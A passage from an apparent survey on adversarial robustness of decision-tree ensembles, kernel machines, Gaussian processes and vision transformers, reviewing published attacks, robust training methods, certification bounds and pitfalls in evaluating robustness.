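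In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner improved their attack by updating the set of neighbours as the image changes and by starting from nearby images of other classes. They tested it on deep k-nearest neighbours, on a version that uses only the network's second-to-last layer, and on a method by Dubey and colleagues that compresses the features of several layers before the search. All three had looked more robust under weaker attacks, but none was more robust than an adversarially trained network under the new one.

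## Exact computation: decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree has no useful gradient, because it divides the input space into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output. An ensemble adds the outputs of many trees, which makes the boxes smaller but leaves the output constant within each one. Some defenders treat this as protection. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), for example, adds two kinds of boosted trees to a network intrusion detector on the grounds that gradients give an attacker little information about them.

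The gradient of a tree ensemble can be zero even when the input is very close to a threshold. Suppose that 101 trees, each with a single test, vote on an image. 51 vote for class A and the other 50 vote for class B. One of the 51 tests whether pixel 40 is brighter than 0.3, and the pixel's value is 0.3001. Darkening this pixel by 0.0002 switches that tree's vote, so class B wins by 51 to 50. The gradient is zero before and after the change. An attacker can find such thresholds by reading the trees, querying the model, or using adversarial examples made for a substitute model.

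Ordinary training does nothing to keep thresholds away from the data, because it chooses each test by counting the examples of each class on either side. An example counts the same whether it lies 0.0001 or 0.5 from the threshold.

### The smallest evasion of an ensemble

For a single tree, we can find the minimal perturbation by measuring the distance from the input to every box with a different label. The trees in an ensemble cut the space in different places, so the number of combined boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proved that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score from an ensemble is NP-complete.

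Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into trees. The problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". Each condition becomes a small tree with a single path that corresponds to breaking it. The leaf at the end of that path is worth minus the number of conditions, and every other leaf is worth +1. With 13 conditions, an input that satisfies them all scores 13, while an input that breaks even one scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the original problem.

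The ensembles that people use in practice are often easier than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues write the search for the minimal perturbation as a mixed integer linear program, which is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their toy example is one tree with two features, x₀ and x₁:

- if x₀ < 2, the score is −2 when x₀ < 1 and +1 otherwise;
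- if x₀ ≥ 2, the score is −1 when x₁ < 1 and +2 otherwise.

The input (0, 3) scores −2, and the attacker needs a score of at least 0. The variable p₀ equals 1 if x₀ < 2, p₁ equals 1 if x₀ < 1, and p₂ equals 1 if x₁ < 1. Each equals 0 otherwise. The variables l₁ to l₄ represent the four leaves in the order above, and the variable for the leaf that the input reaches equals 1.

| Constraint | What it ensures |
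|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₀ | a value below 1 is also below 2 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | the input reaches exactly one leaf |
| l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄) | the leaf agrees with the test x₀ < 2 |
| l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ | the leaf agrees with the test x₀ < 1 |
| l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄ | the leaf agrees with the test x₁ < 1 |
| −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 | the model mislabels the input |

For an L2 attack, the solver minimizes 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂, which is the squared distance from (0, 3) to the nearest point that gives those test results. Two leaves have a high enough score. Reaching +2 requires raising x₀ to 2, a squared distance of 4, while reaching +1 only requires raising it to 1, so the minimal perturbation is 1. In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, trees with the same test share its variable, and the mislabel constraint sums over the leaves of all the trees. The program grows in proportion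 to the model, but the solving time can grow much faster.

### Seven models on the same digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used this method to compare seven classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image, measured in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, that would make a model misclassify it. Two of the models were logistic regressions, with a test error of 1.5%. The other five, with errors of 0.20% to 0.25%, were an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees, a random forest of 80 trees, a shallow maxout network, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel.

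The boosted trees and the random forest were the most brittle models in all four norms. The support vector machine appeared hardest to evade. The neural network and the maxout network were about equally brittle. The linear model with an L1 penalty was more brittle than the one with an L2 penalty because its weight is concentrated on fewer pixels.

Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact minimal perturbations for the trees, the linear models and the maxout network, so the trees are definitely more brittle than the other models in this group. For the neural network and the support vector machine, they had only the smallest perturbations their attacks found, which are upper bounds on the true minimum. A stronger attack might show that the support vector machine is not the most robust model, or narrow the gap between the neural network and the trees.

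All seven models learned from the same images, so the differences between them come from their form and how they were fitted. The comparison is also evidence against linearity as a general explanation of adversarial examples. Boosted trees are highly nonlinear, yet they were easier to fool than the linear models, even though the linear models made six times as many errors.

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to harden the boosted trees. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to fool the ensemble built so far, and added the altered images to the training set. The hardened model had a slightly lower test error, 0.20%, and appeared more robust than the support vector machine under L0 attacks. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, it was less robust than the original trees. The solver could not finish on the hardened model, so its robustness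 figures are upper bounds, and the true values may be lower but not higher. The L0 gain is therefore uncertain, but the losses in the other norms are certain. Adversarial training of linear models has a similar side effect.

### Choosing splits with the attacker in mind

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest that the hardening failed because each round trains only the newest tree on the latest attacks, leaving the earliest trees, built when the model had seen few adversarial examples, as weak points in the ensemble. The paper's method instead makes every split robust, starting with the first tree.

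An ordinary algorithm picks the feature and threshold with the best score at each node. Chen and colleagues instead pick the pair with the best score after an attacker has moved the training examples by up to ε. In their ten-point example, a split on one feature classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can make every answer wrong. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but still does so under any allowed change.

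Only examples within ε of the threshold can cross it, but checking every combination of crossings takes exponential time. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check just four cases: no example moves, all the movable ones go left, all go right, or all swap sides. They tested the method in XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. On five two-class datasets, they could compute the average minimal L-infinity perturbation with the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues.

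| Dataset | Minimal perturbation, ordinary | Robust | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Breast cancer | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| cod-rna | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |

The digits are the most informative case. With the same data and the same kind of model, a different rule for choosing splits made the ensemble almost five times as robust and lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Most of the ordinary ensemble's fragility on this task therefore came from how it was fitted, and accuracy did not depend on fragile features. This task is easy, however. On cod-rna and ijcnn1, the robustness gains were smaller and accuracy fell, as we would expect if some of the useful patterns in those data are fragile.

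Exact computation also showed that a black-box attack had made the ordinary digit model look more robust than it was. The attack found changes that averaged 0.168, more than two and a half times the true minimum of 0.064.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) argue in *TREANT* that four cases do not cover everything an attacker might do. They add that training builds a tree one split at a time, whereas the attacker sees the finished tree, so a split that looked safe on its own may become a weak point once more splits are added below it. Their algorithm, Treant, minimizes the loss under attack directly and passes constraints down the tree so it can reject later splits that would give the attacker a better option. In their tests, Chen and colleagues' trees were even easier to evade than those hardened by Kantchelian and colleagues' method. This may be partly because the tests used a different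 kind of attacker from the L-infinity one that Chen and colleagues had designed for.

Treant is slow because it runs a numerical solver for every split it learns. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaced the solver with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, scores splits by Gini impurity, which is lowest when each side contains only one class. The attacker does the most damage by giving both sides the same mix of classes. Suppose that a split puts 20 benign examples on the left, and 80 benign and 50 malicious ones on the right, and that the attacker can move up to 20 of the malicious examples to the left. If the attacker moves 10, a third of the examples on each side are malicious, and the split no longer helps to separate the classes. GROOT calculates directly how many examples the attacker should move, which makes it about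 a hundred times faster than Treant.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared these methods on six datasets and checked robustness exactly. They set the L-infinity budget separately for each dataset, at the size that made an ordinary random forest lose about a tenth of its correct answers. The budgets ranged from 0.06 for German credit records down to 0.00015 for card fraud. The fraud data gave the most striking results:

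| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| Random forest with GROOT splits | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Random forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees with Chen and colleagues' splits | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| Robust Boost, which builds robustness into the boosting loss | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |

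Treant did not finish on this dataset within the 48 hours allowed for tuning, training and checking. The ordinary forest lost far more than the intended tenth of its accuracy, probably because Gerlach and colleagues retuned it after setting the budget. If so, a forest's robustness depends heavily on settings such as tree depth. In their separate tests on the larger datasets, deeper forests tended to be easier to fool, while the number of trees made little difference.

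The gains from robust training were much smaller on other datasets. On census data, the ordinary forest already had 84% robust accuracy and 85% clean accuracy, which left little room for improvement. Gerlach and colleagues also suspect that some ordinary boosted ensembles were robust on the fraud data because they mostly predicted the majority class.

### Attacks that need no gradient

Exact computation can take too long for large ensembles (Chen and colleagues' solver timed out on two of their datasets), so evaluators often rely on black-box attacks. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) show how much the choice of attack matters. They tested XGBoost and random forests on four security datasets, changing each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their robustness index is the average accuracy under attack over all perturbation sizes from zero to that maximum.

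On a dataset of phishing websites, XGBoost had a clean accuracy of 0.981. Its robustness index was 0.980 under ZOO, which estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring the change in output, but 0.362 under Square Attack, the random search used in AutoAttack. The two indices differed by at least 0.5 on all four datasets. A small change to a feature usually leaves the input in the same box, where the output is constant, so ZOO measures a gradient of zero and moves the input more or less at random. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not help.

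Rajhans and Khawarev then added examples perturbed by Square Attack, equal in number to a quarter of the training set, and retrained the models. XGBoost's index under Square Attack on the phishing data rose from 0.372, the baseline in this experiment, to 0.755, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. The random forest's index on the same data fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.720. XGBoost's 0.755 is an upper bound, measured with the same attack that produced the extra training examples. Square Attack was also limited to 150 queries per input, so it may have missed many adversarial examples.

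Boosted trees do much better against accidental errors. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested models that estimate a quantity such as heart rate or tyre temperature from several sensors. They corrupted one sensor at a time with ten kinds of fault, including drift, noise and a stuck reading. Over nine datasets, the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and CatBoost had the best average ranks for error under these faults. They had no special training, yet ranked ahead of neural networks that had been trained for robustness.

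This does not conflict with the attack results, because faults, unlike attacks, are not chosen to cross the nearest threshold. Averaging over many faults also hides the worst cases. On every dataset, at least one fault made XGBoost no better than always predicting the average target value, and on the tyre data this happened at the lowest severity tested.

### What a small change means for tabular data

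In an image, every pixel has the same scale, and a small enough change to all of them is invisible. In tabular data, one column may hold an age, another a price and another a yes-or-no answer, but an L-infinity budget applies the same limit to every column. Many of the phishing features take only two or three values. A yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a change of 0.3 standard deviations moves it by at most 0.15, to a value that no real website can have. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that their attacks do not keep the features valid.

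An attack can flip a yes-or-no answer, but that may not be a small change. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports L1 attacks on small single trees for three datasets about credit and reoffending, with all features converted to yes-or-no answers. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy. How worrying this is depends on whether a real applicant could change the same answers the attack did.

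Calzavara and colleagues therefore describe the attacker by rules. Each rule states which feature the attacker can change, for which starting values, by how much, and how much of a total budget the change uses. A rule for loan applications might let someone with an income between 20,000 and 50,000 overstate it by up to 2,000, using 1 unit of the budget. With a budget of 3, the applicant could apply the rule up to three times. The applicant cannot change their age unless a rule allows it. GROOT uses simpler limits on the size and direction of the change to each feature. It can also assume that the attacker alters inputs from only one class. In spam filtering, for example, the sender of a legitimate email has no reason to make it look like spam.

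Limits of this kind can reverse the ranking of model classes. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) trained four detectors on network traffic records and let the attacker change only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker could plausibly control, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets. At the smaller budget in the table, a typical feature can roughly double, and at the larger one it can grow about fivefold. The figures for the trees are lower bounds from the exact method, and those for the neural networks are upper bounds from attacks.

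| Detector | Attacks still detected, smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | at least 99.8% | at least 98.8% |
| XGBoost | at least 100.0% (rounded) | at least 99.3% |
| Convolutional network | at most 90.9% | at most 18.7% |
| Transformer for tabular data | at most 94.6% | at most 66.7% |

The tree ensembles were the most brittle models on the digits, but here they are far more robust than the neural networks, and the direction of the bounds proves this for this attacker. Zaro tentatively suggests that this is because many of the trees' tests use features that the attacker cannot change, such as the server's replies. If so, the robustness depends on the threat model as well as the model, and the same trees might fail if the attacker could alter every feature. The guarantee also covers only altered versions of known attacks. When Zaro left one family of attacks out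 of training at a time, XGBoost detected on average 40.2% of the missing family.

Even a realistic change to an input may alter the correct answer. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) checked about 2,200 test points of a published tree ensemble for ijcnn1 and found that a small change could reverse the decision at 258 of them. At 35 of these, nearby training examples had different labels, so the reversal may well have been right. At 137, all the nearby training examples had the same label, and the other 86 had too few nearby examples to judge.

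Chandra and colleagues propose looking for a more specific fault, which they call a glitch, where the output flips and then flips back as one feature rises slightly. For example, a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical one with 8.65 has almost certainly made a mistake, whatever the right cut-off is. In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, they found that the predicted risk dropped sharply and then recovered as a measure of cell deformity increased over a narrow range. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

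## Side-by-side attacks: kernel machines, Gaussian processes and neural networks

A solver can search the boxes of a tree ensemble or the cells of a nearest-neighbour classifier, but a smooth kernel machine has no such regions. Comparisons between kernel machines and neural networks therefore rely mostly on attacks, which give only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### What sets the gradient

A kernel machine's score is f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K measures similarity. Two common kernels are

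- Gaussian: K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)
- Laplacian: K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖ / σ)

where ‖·‖ is the L2 distance. The length scale σ determines how far away an example can be and still count as similar. The Gaussian kernel is rounded at its peak, while the Laplacian comes to a sharp point. For the Gaussian kernel, the gradient is

∇f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (xᵢ − x) / σ²

Suppose inputs have one feature and there are two training examples, one at +1 with weight +1 and one at −1 with weight −1. The decision boundary is at 0 for any length scale, so the minimal perturbation for an input at 0.5 is always 0.5. With a length scale of 1, the score at 0.5 is 0.56 and the gradient is 0.93. With a length scale of 0.1, the gradient is about 5,000 times smaller because the nearer example is five length scales away. PGD still works, since it uses only the gradient's sign. With a length scale of 0.01,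 the computer rounds both similarities to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero and PGD can't move the input.

A short length scale also weakens certificates. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the change in a kernel machine's output by its norm ‖f‖ times the change in its features. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale σ, an L2 change of size r moves the features by √(2 − 2exp(−r²/2σ²)), or about r/σ when r is small. In the example, the bound guarantees that the label won't change for L2 changes up to 0.43 at a length scale of 1, but only up to 0.0000003 at a length scale of 0.1. The two kernels are equally robust at this input, but the narrower one is harder to attack and to certify.

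Regularization changes the weights αᵢ. Kernel ridge regression fits the labels by squared error with a penalty λ on ‖f‖². The penalty multiplies the contribution of each eigenvector of the kernel matrix by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is its eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1, an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 keeps 99% of its contribution, and one with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps 9%. This should improve robustness if the fragile features have small eigenvalues, as Tsilivis and Kempe found for the neural tangent kernel.

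### Kernel machines against networks

Yadav and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. Their main datasets were Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST), all made up of small greyscale images in ten classes. They trained Gaussian and Laplacian kernel machines using ridge regression, support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression. The neural networks were fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. They chose each model's settings by clean accuracy alone.

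The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD with L-infinity budgets, after ordinary training.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
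| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| LeNet-5 | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |

On Fashion-MNIST, Laplacian ridge regression and LeNet differ by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy on clean images, but LeNet is 39 points less accurate at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On KMNIST, both convolutional networks are more accurate than the kernel machines at 8/255, and the Laplacian kernel machines overtake them only at larger budgets. The larger network is more accurate than LeNet on clean images but loses accuracy faster as the budget grows, so LeNet's small size does not explain its weakness.

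Gaussian logistic regression gave the most striking result, keeping 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at an attack budget of 40/255 after ordinary training. With adversarial training, a LeNet kept 28.0% and a fully connected network kept 20.1%. However, those networks were trained at a budget of 16/255, and adversarial training often protects poorly against attacks larger than those used in training.

Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation needed to fool each model on each image. On 423 KMNIST images, the median for kernel logistic regression was nearly twice that for the adversarially trained networks. These estimates come from repeated attacks, so they are upper bounds too.

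The differences on colour photographs were small and mixed. Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by at most about four percentage points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under L2 attacks and better under L-infinity attacks. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as a fully connected network.

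### How far to trust the 73.4%

The same Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5% on KMNIST at 40/255 when fitted by ridge regression and 16.2% as an SVM. The study's detailed results give 3.9% for the SVM, so these figures are uncertain. All three models have the same functional form and training data. Either the training method matters far more than the form, or the attacks work worse on logistic regression.

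Yadav and colleagues used PGD with 100 steps of fixed size and only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which is also a version of PGD. Both attacks maximize the cross-entropy loss. If a model's scores are all close to zero, as they can be with a short length scale, the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to all ten classes. The gradient of the loss then pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes at once, although the attacker needs to reach only one.

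Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, a black-box attack. It shifts every pixel slightly up or down at random, measures how the loss changes, and averages many trials to estimate the gradient. PGD reduced accuracy more than SPSA on almost every model, which they take as evidence against masking. But SPSA was a weak test. On KMNIST at 40/255, it left the Gaussian SVM with 58.9% accuracy, while PGD left it with 3.9%. SPSA also fails where the loss itself is flat. The detailed SPSA results for ordinary Gaussian logistic regression cover Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, but not KMNIST.

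One related model, a random-feature classifier that approximates a Laplacian kernel machine, did have masked gradients. It kept 71.2% accuracy on KMNIST under PGD at 40/255, almost the same as Gaussian logistic regression, but SPSA reduced this to 8.1%. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the Laplacian kernel's random weights, a few of which are extremely large and make the output ripple. A ripple such as 0.01 × sin(1000x) moves the output by at most 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, so the gradient mostly reflects the ripples rather than the overall trend.

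Han and Rubinstein (2017) give a more direct reason for doubt in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*. They attacked Gaussian SVMs on handwritten digits by following the gradient of the current class's score. When they tried to turn 3s into 4s, shortening the length scale from 7.1 to 2 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 14.8%, while clean accuracy stayed at 99.5%. The narrower kernel seemed to add robustness without reducing accuracy.

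Han and Rubinstein found that the attack was getting stuck. With a short length scale, there is a gap between the classes where all similarities are close to zero, and a step that lowers the current class's score may also lower its rival's. They therefore followed the gradient of the ratio of the two highest scores. This raised the success rate against ten-class SVMs with a length scale of 1 from about 24% to 100%, which showed that the models' apparent robustness was a failure of the attack. The average L1 change was about 18, slightly less than the same attack needed for linear SVMs (about 20). The ratio attack needs two positive scores and cannot handle two-class problems, so the result for 3s and 4s remains untested.

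Yadav and colleagues tried length scales of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for logistic regression, and Han and Rubinstein's first attack had already begun to fail at about 3. Yadav and colleagues also report that shorter length scales made Laplacian kernel machines more robust, and that smoother kernels were less robust on three of four datasets. Failing attacks could produce the same pattern. However, Yadav and colleagues' PGD attack uses the scores of all classes and worked very well on the Gaussian SVM, so it does not fail on kernel machines in general.

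Four further attacks would test the result properly:

- the other three parts of AutoAttack, which include a loss that ignores the scale of the scores;
- Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack, with enough numerical precision that small similarities do not become zero;
- an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and starts from an image of another class and moves back towards the original;
- adversarial examples made against the same model refitted with a longer length scale, where gradients are more informative.

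Even if the figures hold up, the most robust kernel machines give up some clean accuracy. Gaussian logistic regression reached 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST, against 93.6% for WideResNet. Laplacian ridge regression is better evidence against attributing vulnerability to the data alone, because it nearly matches LeNet's clean accuracy. But it is still 3.3 points behind WideResNet, so the larger network may be using fragile patterns that the kernel machine does not use.

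Kernel machines did less well in earlier studies. In the thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues say that Wang tested SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels, and they attribute their own better results to careful tuning. In the 2016 comparison of seven models on handwritten digits, a Gaussian SVM seemed the hardest to fool, but that ranking also depended on the attack used.

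### Adversarial training, random features and learned features

Yadav and colleagues also trained kernel machines to resist attacks. For two classes, they added a penalty of ε times the L1 norm of the gradient at each training example, which approximates the largest change that an L-infinity perturbation of size ε can cause. The Gaussian kernel model trained with their ten-class version had 88.4% clean accuracy on KMNIST and 82.4% under attack at 20/255. Training took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

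Random-feature classifiers with Gaussian kernels became more robust as the number of features grew. On Fashion-MNIST, a classifier with 50,000 features had 89.7% clean accuracy and 42.9% accuracy under attack at 8/255, which was better than LeNet but well below the Laplacian kernel machines. SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD, so there was no sign of gradient masking. Hassani and Javanmard had proved a theorem suggesting that more random features reduce robustness, but it covers adversarially trained regression with evenly spread features, so the two results may not conflict.

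A recursive feature machine learns which directions matter, whereas an ordinary kernel machine measures similarity the same way throughout training. It fits a kernel machine, calculates the gradient ∇f at every training example, and averages the products ∇f ∇fᵀ into a matrix M. It refits the model with distances stretched according to the square root of M, and repeats. If the average squared gradient is 4 for one pixel and 0.01 for another, with no correlation between them, a change in the first pixel counts 20 times as much in the next round as the same change in the second. This improves accuracy if the first pixel is informative, but an attacker can also exploit the stretching.

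On SVHN, feature learning raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness to all but the smallest changes:

| L-infinity budget | Gaussian kernel machine | After feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |

Laplacian kernel machines also lost robustness with each extra round of feature learning, even though only the learned distance measure changes between rounds and the data and base kernel stay the same. The model gains accuracy partly by relying on directions in which small changes have large effects, as the data-level explanation predicts. But the base kernel machine is so inaccurate on SVHN that its robustness has little practical use.

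On tabular data, the effect of feature learning varied. Yadav and colleagues used an attack that keeps each altered record valid, for example by respecting the allowed values of a category. These are the results at the smallest budget, as clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack:

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
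| Phishing websites | 94.8%, 42.0% | 92.6%, 31.1% | 95.2%, 63.5% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8%, 84.3% | 89.7%, 85.7% | 89.7%, 75.0% |
| Adult (census income) | 84.3%, 64.2% | 72.4%, 51.2% | 80.8%, 38.0% |

The accuracies under attack were measured only on altered records that satisfied all the constraints, so they may come from different records for different models. The bank results are also easy to misread because about 88% of the customers in that dataset declined the bank's offer. A model that always predicts "no" would therefore score about 88% with or without an attack.

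### Attacks on Gaussian processes

The same gradient attacks work on a Gaussian process, because its mean prediction has the same form as a kernel machine's score. Its predictive variance is low near the training data and high far from it, so checking for high variance might detect adversarial examples far from the data.

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, attacked Gaussian process classifiers on four two-class tasks. These were malware detection on 439,563 programs, spam detection on 4,601 emails, and telling apart two different pairs of handwritten digits. The classifiers had clean accuracies between 92.7% and 99.6%. One attack was a version of the fast gradient sign method. Another repeatedly set the most influential feature to an extreme value until the label changed. They also used attacks made for neural networks and linear SVMs.

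Most attacks changed the model's uncertainty, but larger perturbations did not always cause larger changes. Grosse and colleagues then rejected any input whose average prediction or variance fell outside the range that covered 95% of ordinary inputs. This caught most attacks on the spam data, gave mixed results for 1s and 9s, and worked poorly for 3s and 8s and for malware. Attacks that minimized the L2 change seemed to escape detection most often, probably because a Gaussian kernel measures similarity only by L2 distance, so a small L2 change barely affects the variance. None of these attacks was designed to keep the uncertainty normal, and an adaptive attack that did would probably escape more often.

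### Certificates for Gaussian processes

Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, prove a minimum number of features that an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction for one class into a confident prediction for the other. They call a prediction confident if its score falls in the lowest or highest 5% of scores on the training data. Their algorithm divides the input space into slices to calculate an upper limit on how much changing each feature could raise the score anywhere in the space. It then adds these limits, largest first, until the total covers the gap between the two confident scores.

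In an example with three features and 200 training points, an attacker had to raise the score by 3.97 to close the gap. The algorithm proved that changing any two features could raise it by at most 3.94, so the attacker would have to change all three. The largest rise in a million trials was 3.49, so the limit was fairly tight.

On images of 3s and 5s shrunk to 8×8 pixels, a Gaussian process with a length scale of 2, trained on 100 images, was over 80% accurate, and an attack had to change at least three pixels. Logistic regression was about 70% accurate, with a guarantee of two pixels. With 1,000 full-size digits, some settings guaranteed that an attack would have to change dozens of pixels. Longer length scales strengthen the guarantee by reducing the effect of each pixel. The bound loosens as the training set grows, so Smith and colleagues summarized the 1,000 digits with four representative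 points. The guarantee holds for all future inputs, but it does not protect correct predictions that start out uncertain, so it is not a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, certify individual inputs instead. Their method bounds the lowest and highest probability that the model gives to a class anywhere in a region around the input. If these bounds are too loose, it splits the region in two and bounds each part separately. They prove that this reaches any chosen precision in a finite number of steps. Unlike Smith and colleagues' bound, the method accounts for the model's variance and works for any of the usual norms.

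Blaas and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional dataset, the spam emails, and selected features of digits from two or three classes. A Gaussian process classifier has to approximate the distribution of its scores, and on all three datasets a more accurate approximation gave a more robust model. Longer training also helped. The data and the type of kernel stayed the same in these comparisons, so the differences in robustness came from how they fitted the model, including the kernel settings that training adjusts, such as the length scale. The method finishes in a finite number of steps, but that number can be very large. Halving a region once along each of the 57 features of the spam data would give 2⁵⁷ parts, so the method is practical only if it can settle large regions without splitting them this finely. Neither group certified a ten-class model like the ones that Yadav and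 colleagues attacked.

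## Side-by-side attacks: convolutional networks and vision transformers

Convolutional networks and vision transformers both have informative gradients, so the same white-box attacks work on both. The main difficulty in comparing them, which Bai and colleagues raised, is that differences in size and training can be mistaken for differences in architecture.

### How the two architectures process an image

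The filters in a convolutional network often cover only 3×3 pixels, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. The same filters apply at every position, so if an object moves, a layer's response moves with it. Many networks then average the responses over all positions before classifying the image, which makes the classification depend little on where the object is, a property called shift invariance.

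ViT-B/16, a typical vision transformer, divides a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each patch produces a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of three matrices, Q, K and V. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key, and the softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1 for each patch. Each patch then receives a weighted average of all the values, so any patch can influence any other from the first layer. The model also receives the position of each patch, so shift invariance is not built in. MLP-Mixer, a third design, also uses patches but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

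The architectures may also rely on different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across an image, such as shading and overall shape, while high frequencies correspond to fine texture and sharp edges.

### Early evidence in favour of transformers

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on published ImageNet models, using 1,000 test images and L-infinity budgets on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results, in percent:

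| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | transformer | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 8.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | transformer with added local processing | 80.1 | 12.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S | transformer with local attention | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
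| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | mixer | 73.8 | 34.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| SEResNet50 | convolutional, with attention over channels | 75.7 | 21.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 71.6 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional, with design features from transformers | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
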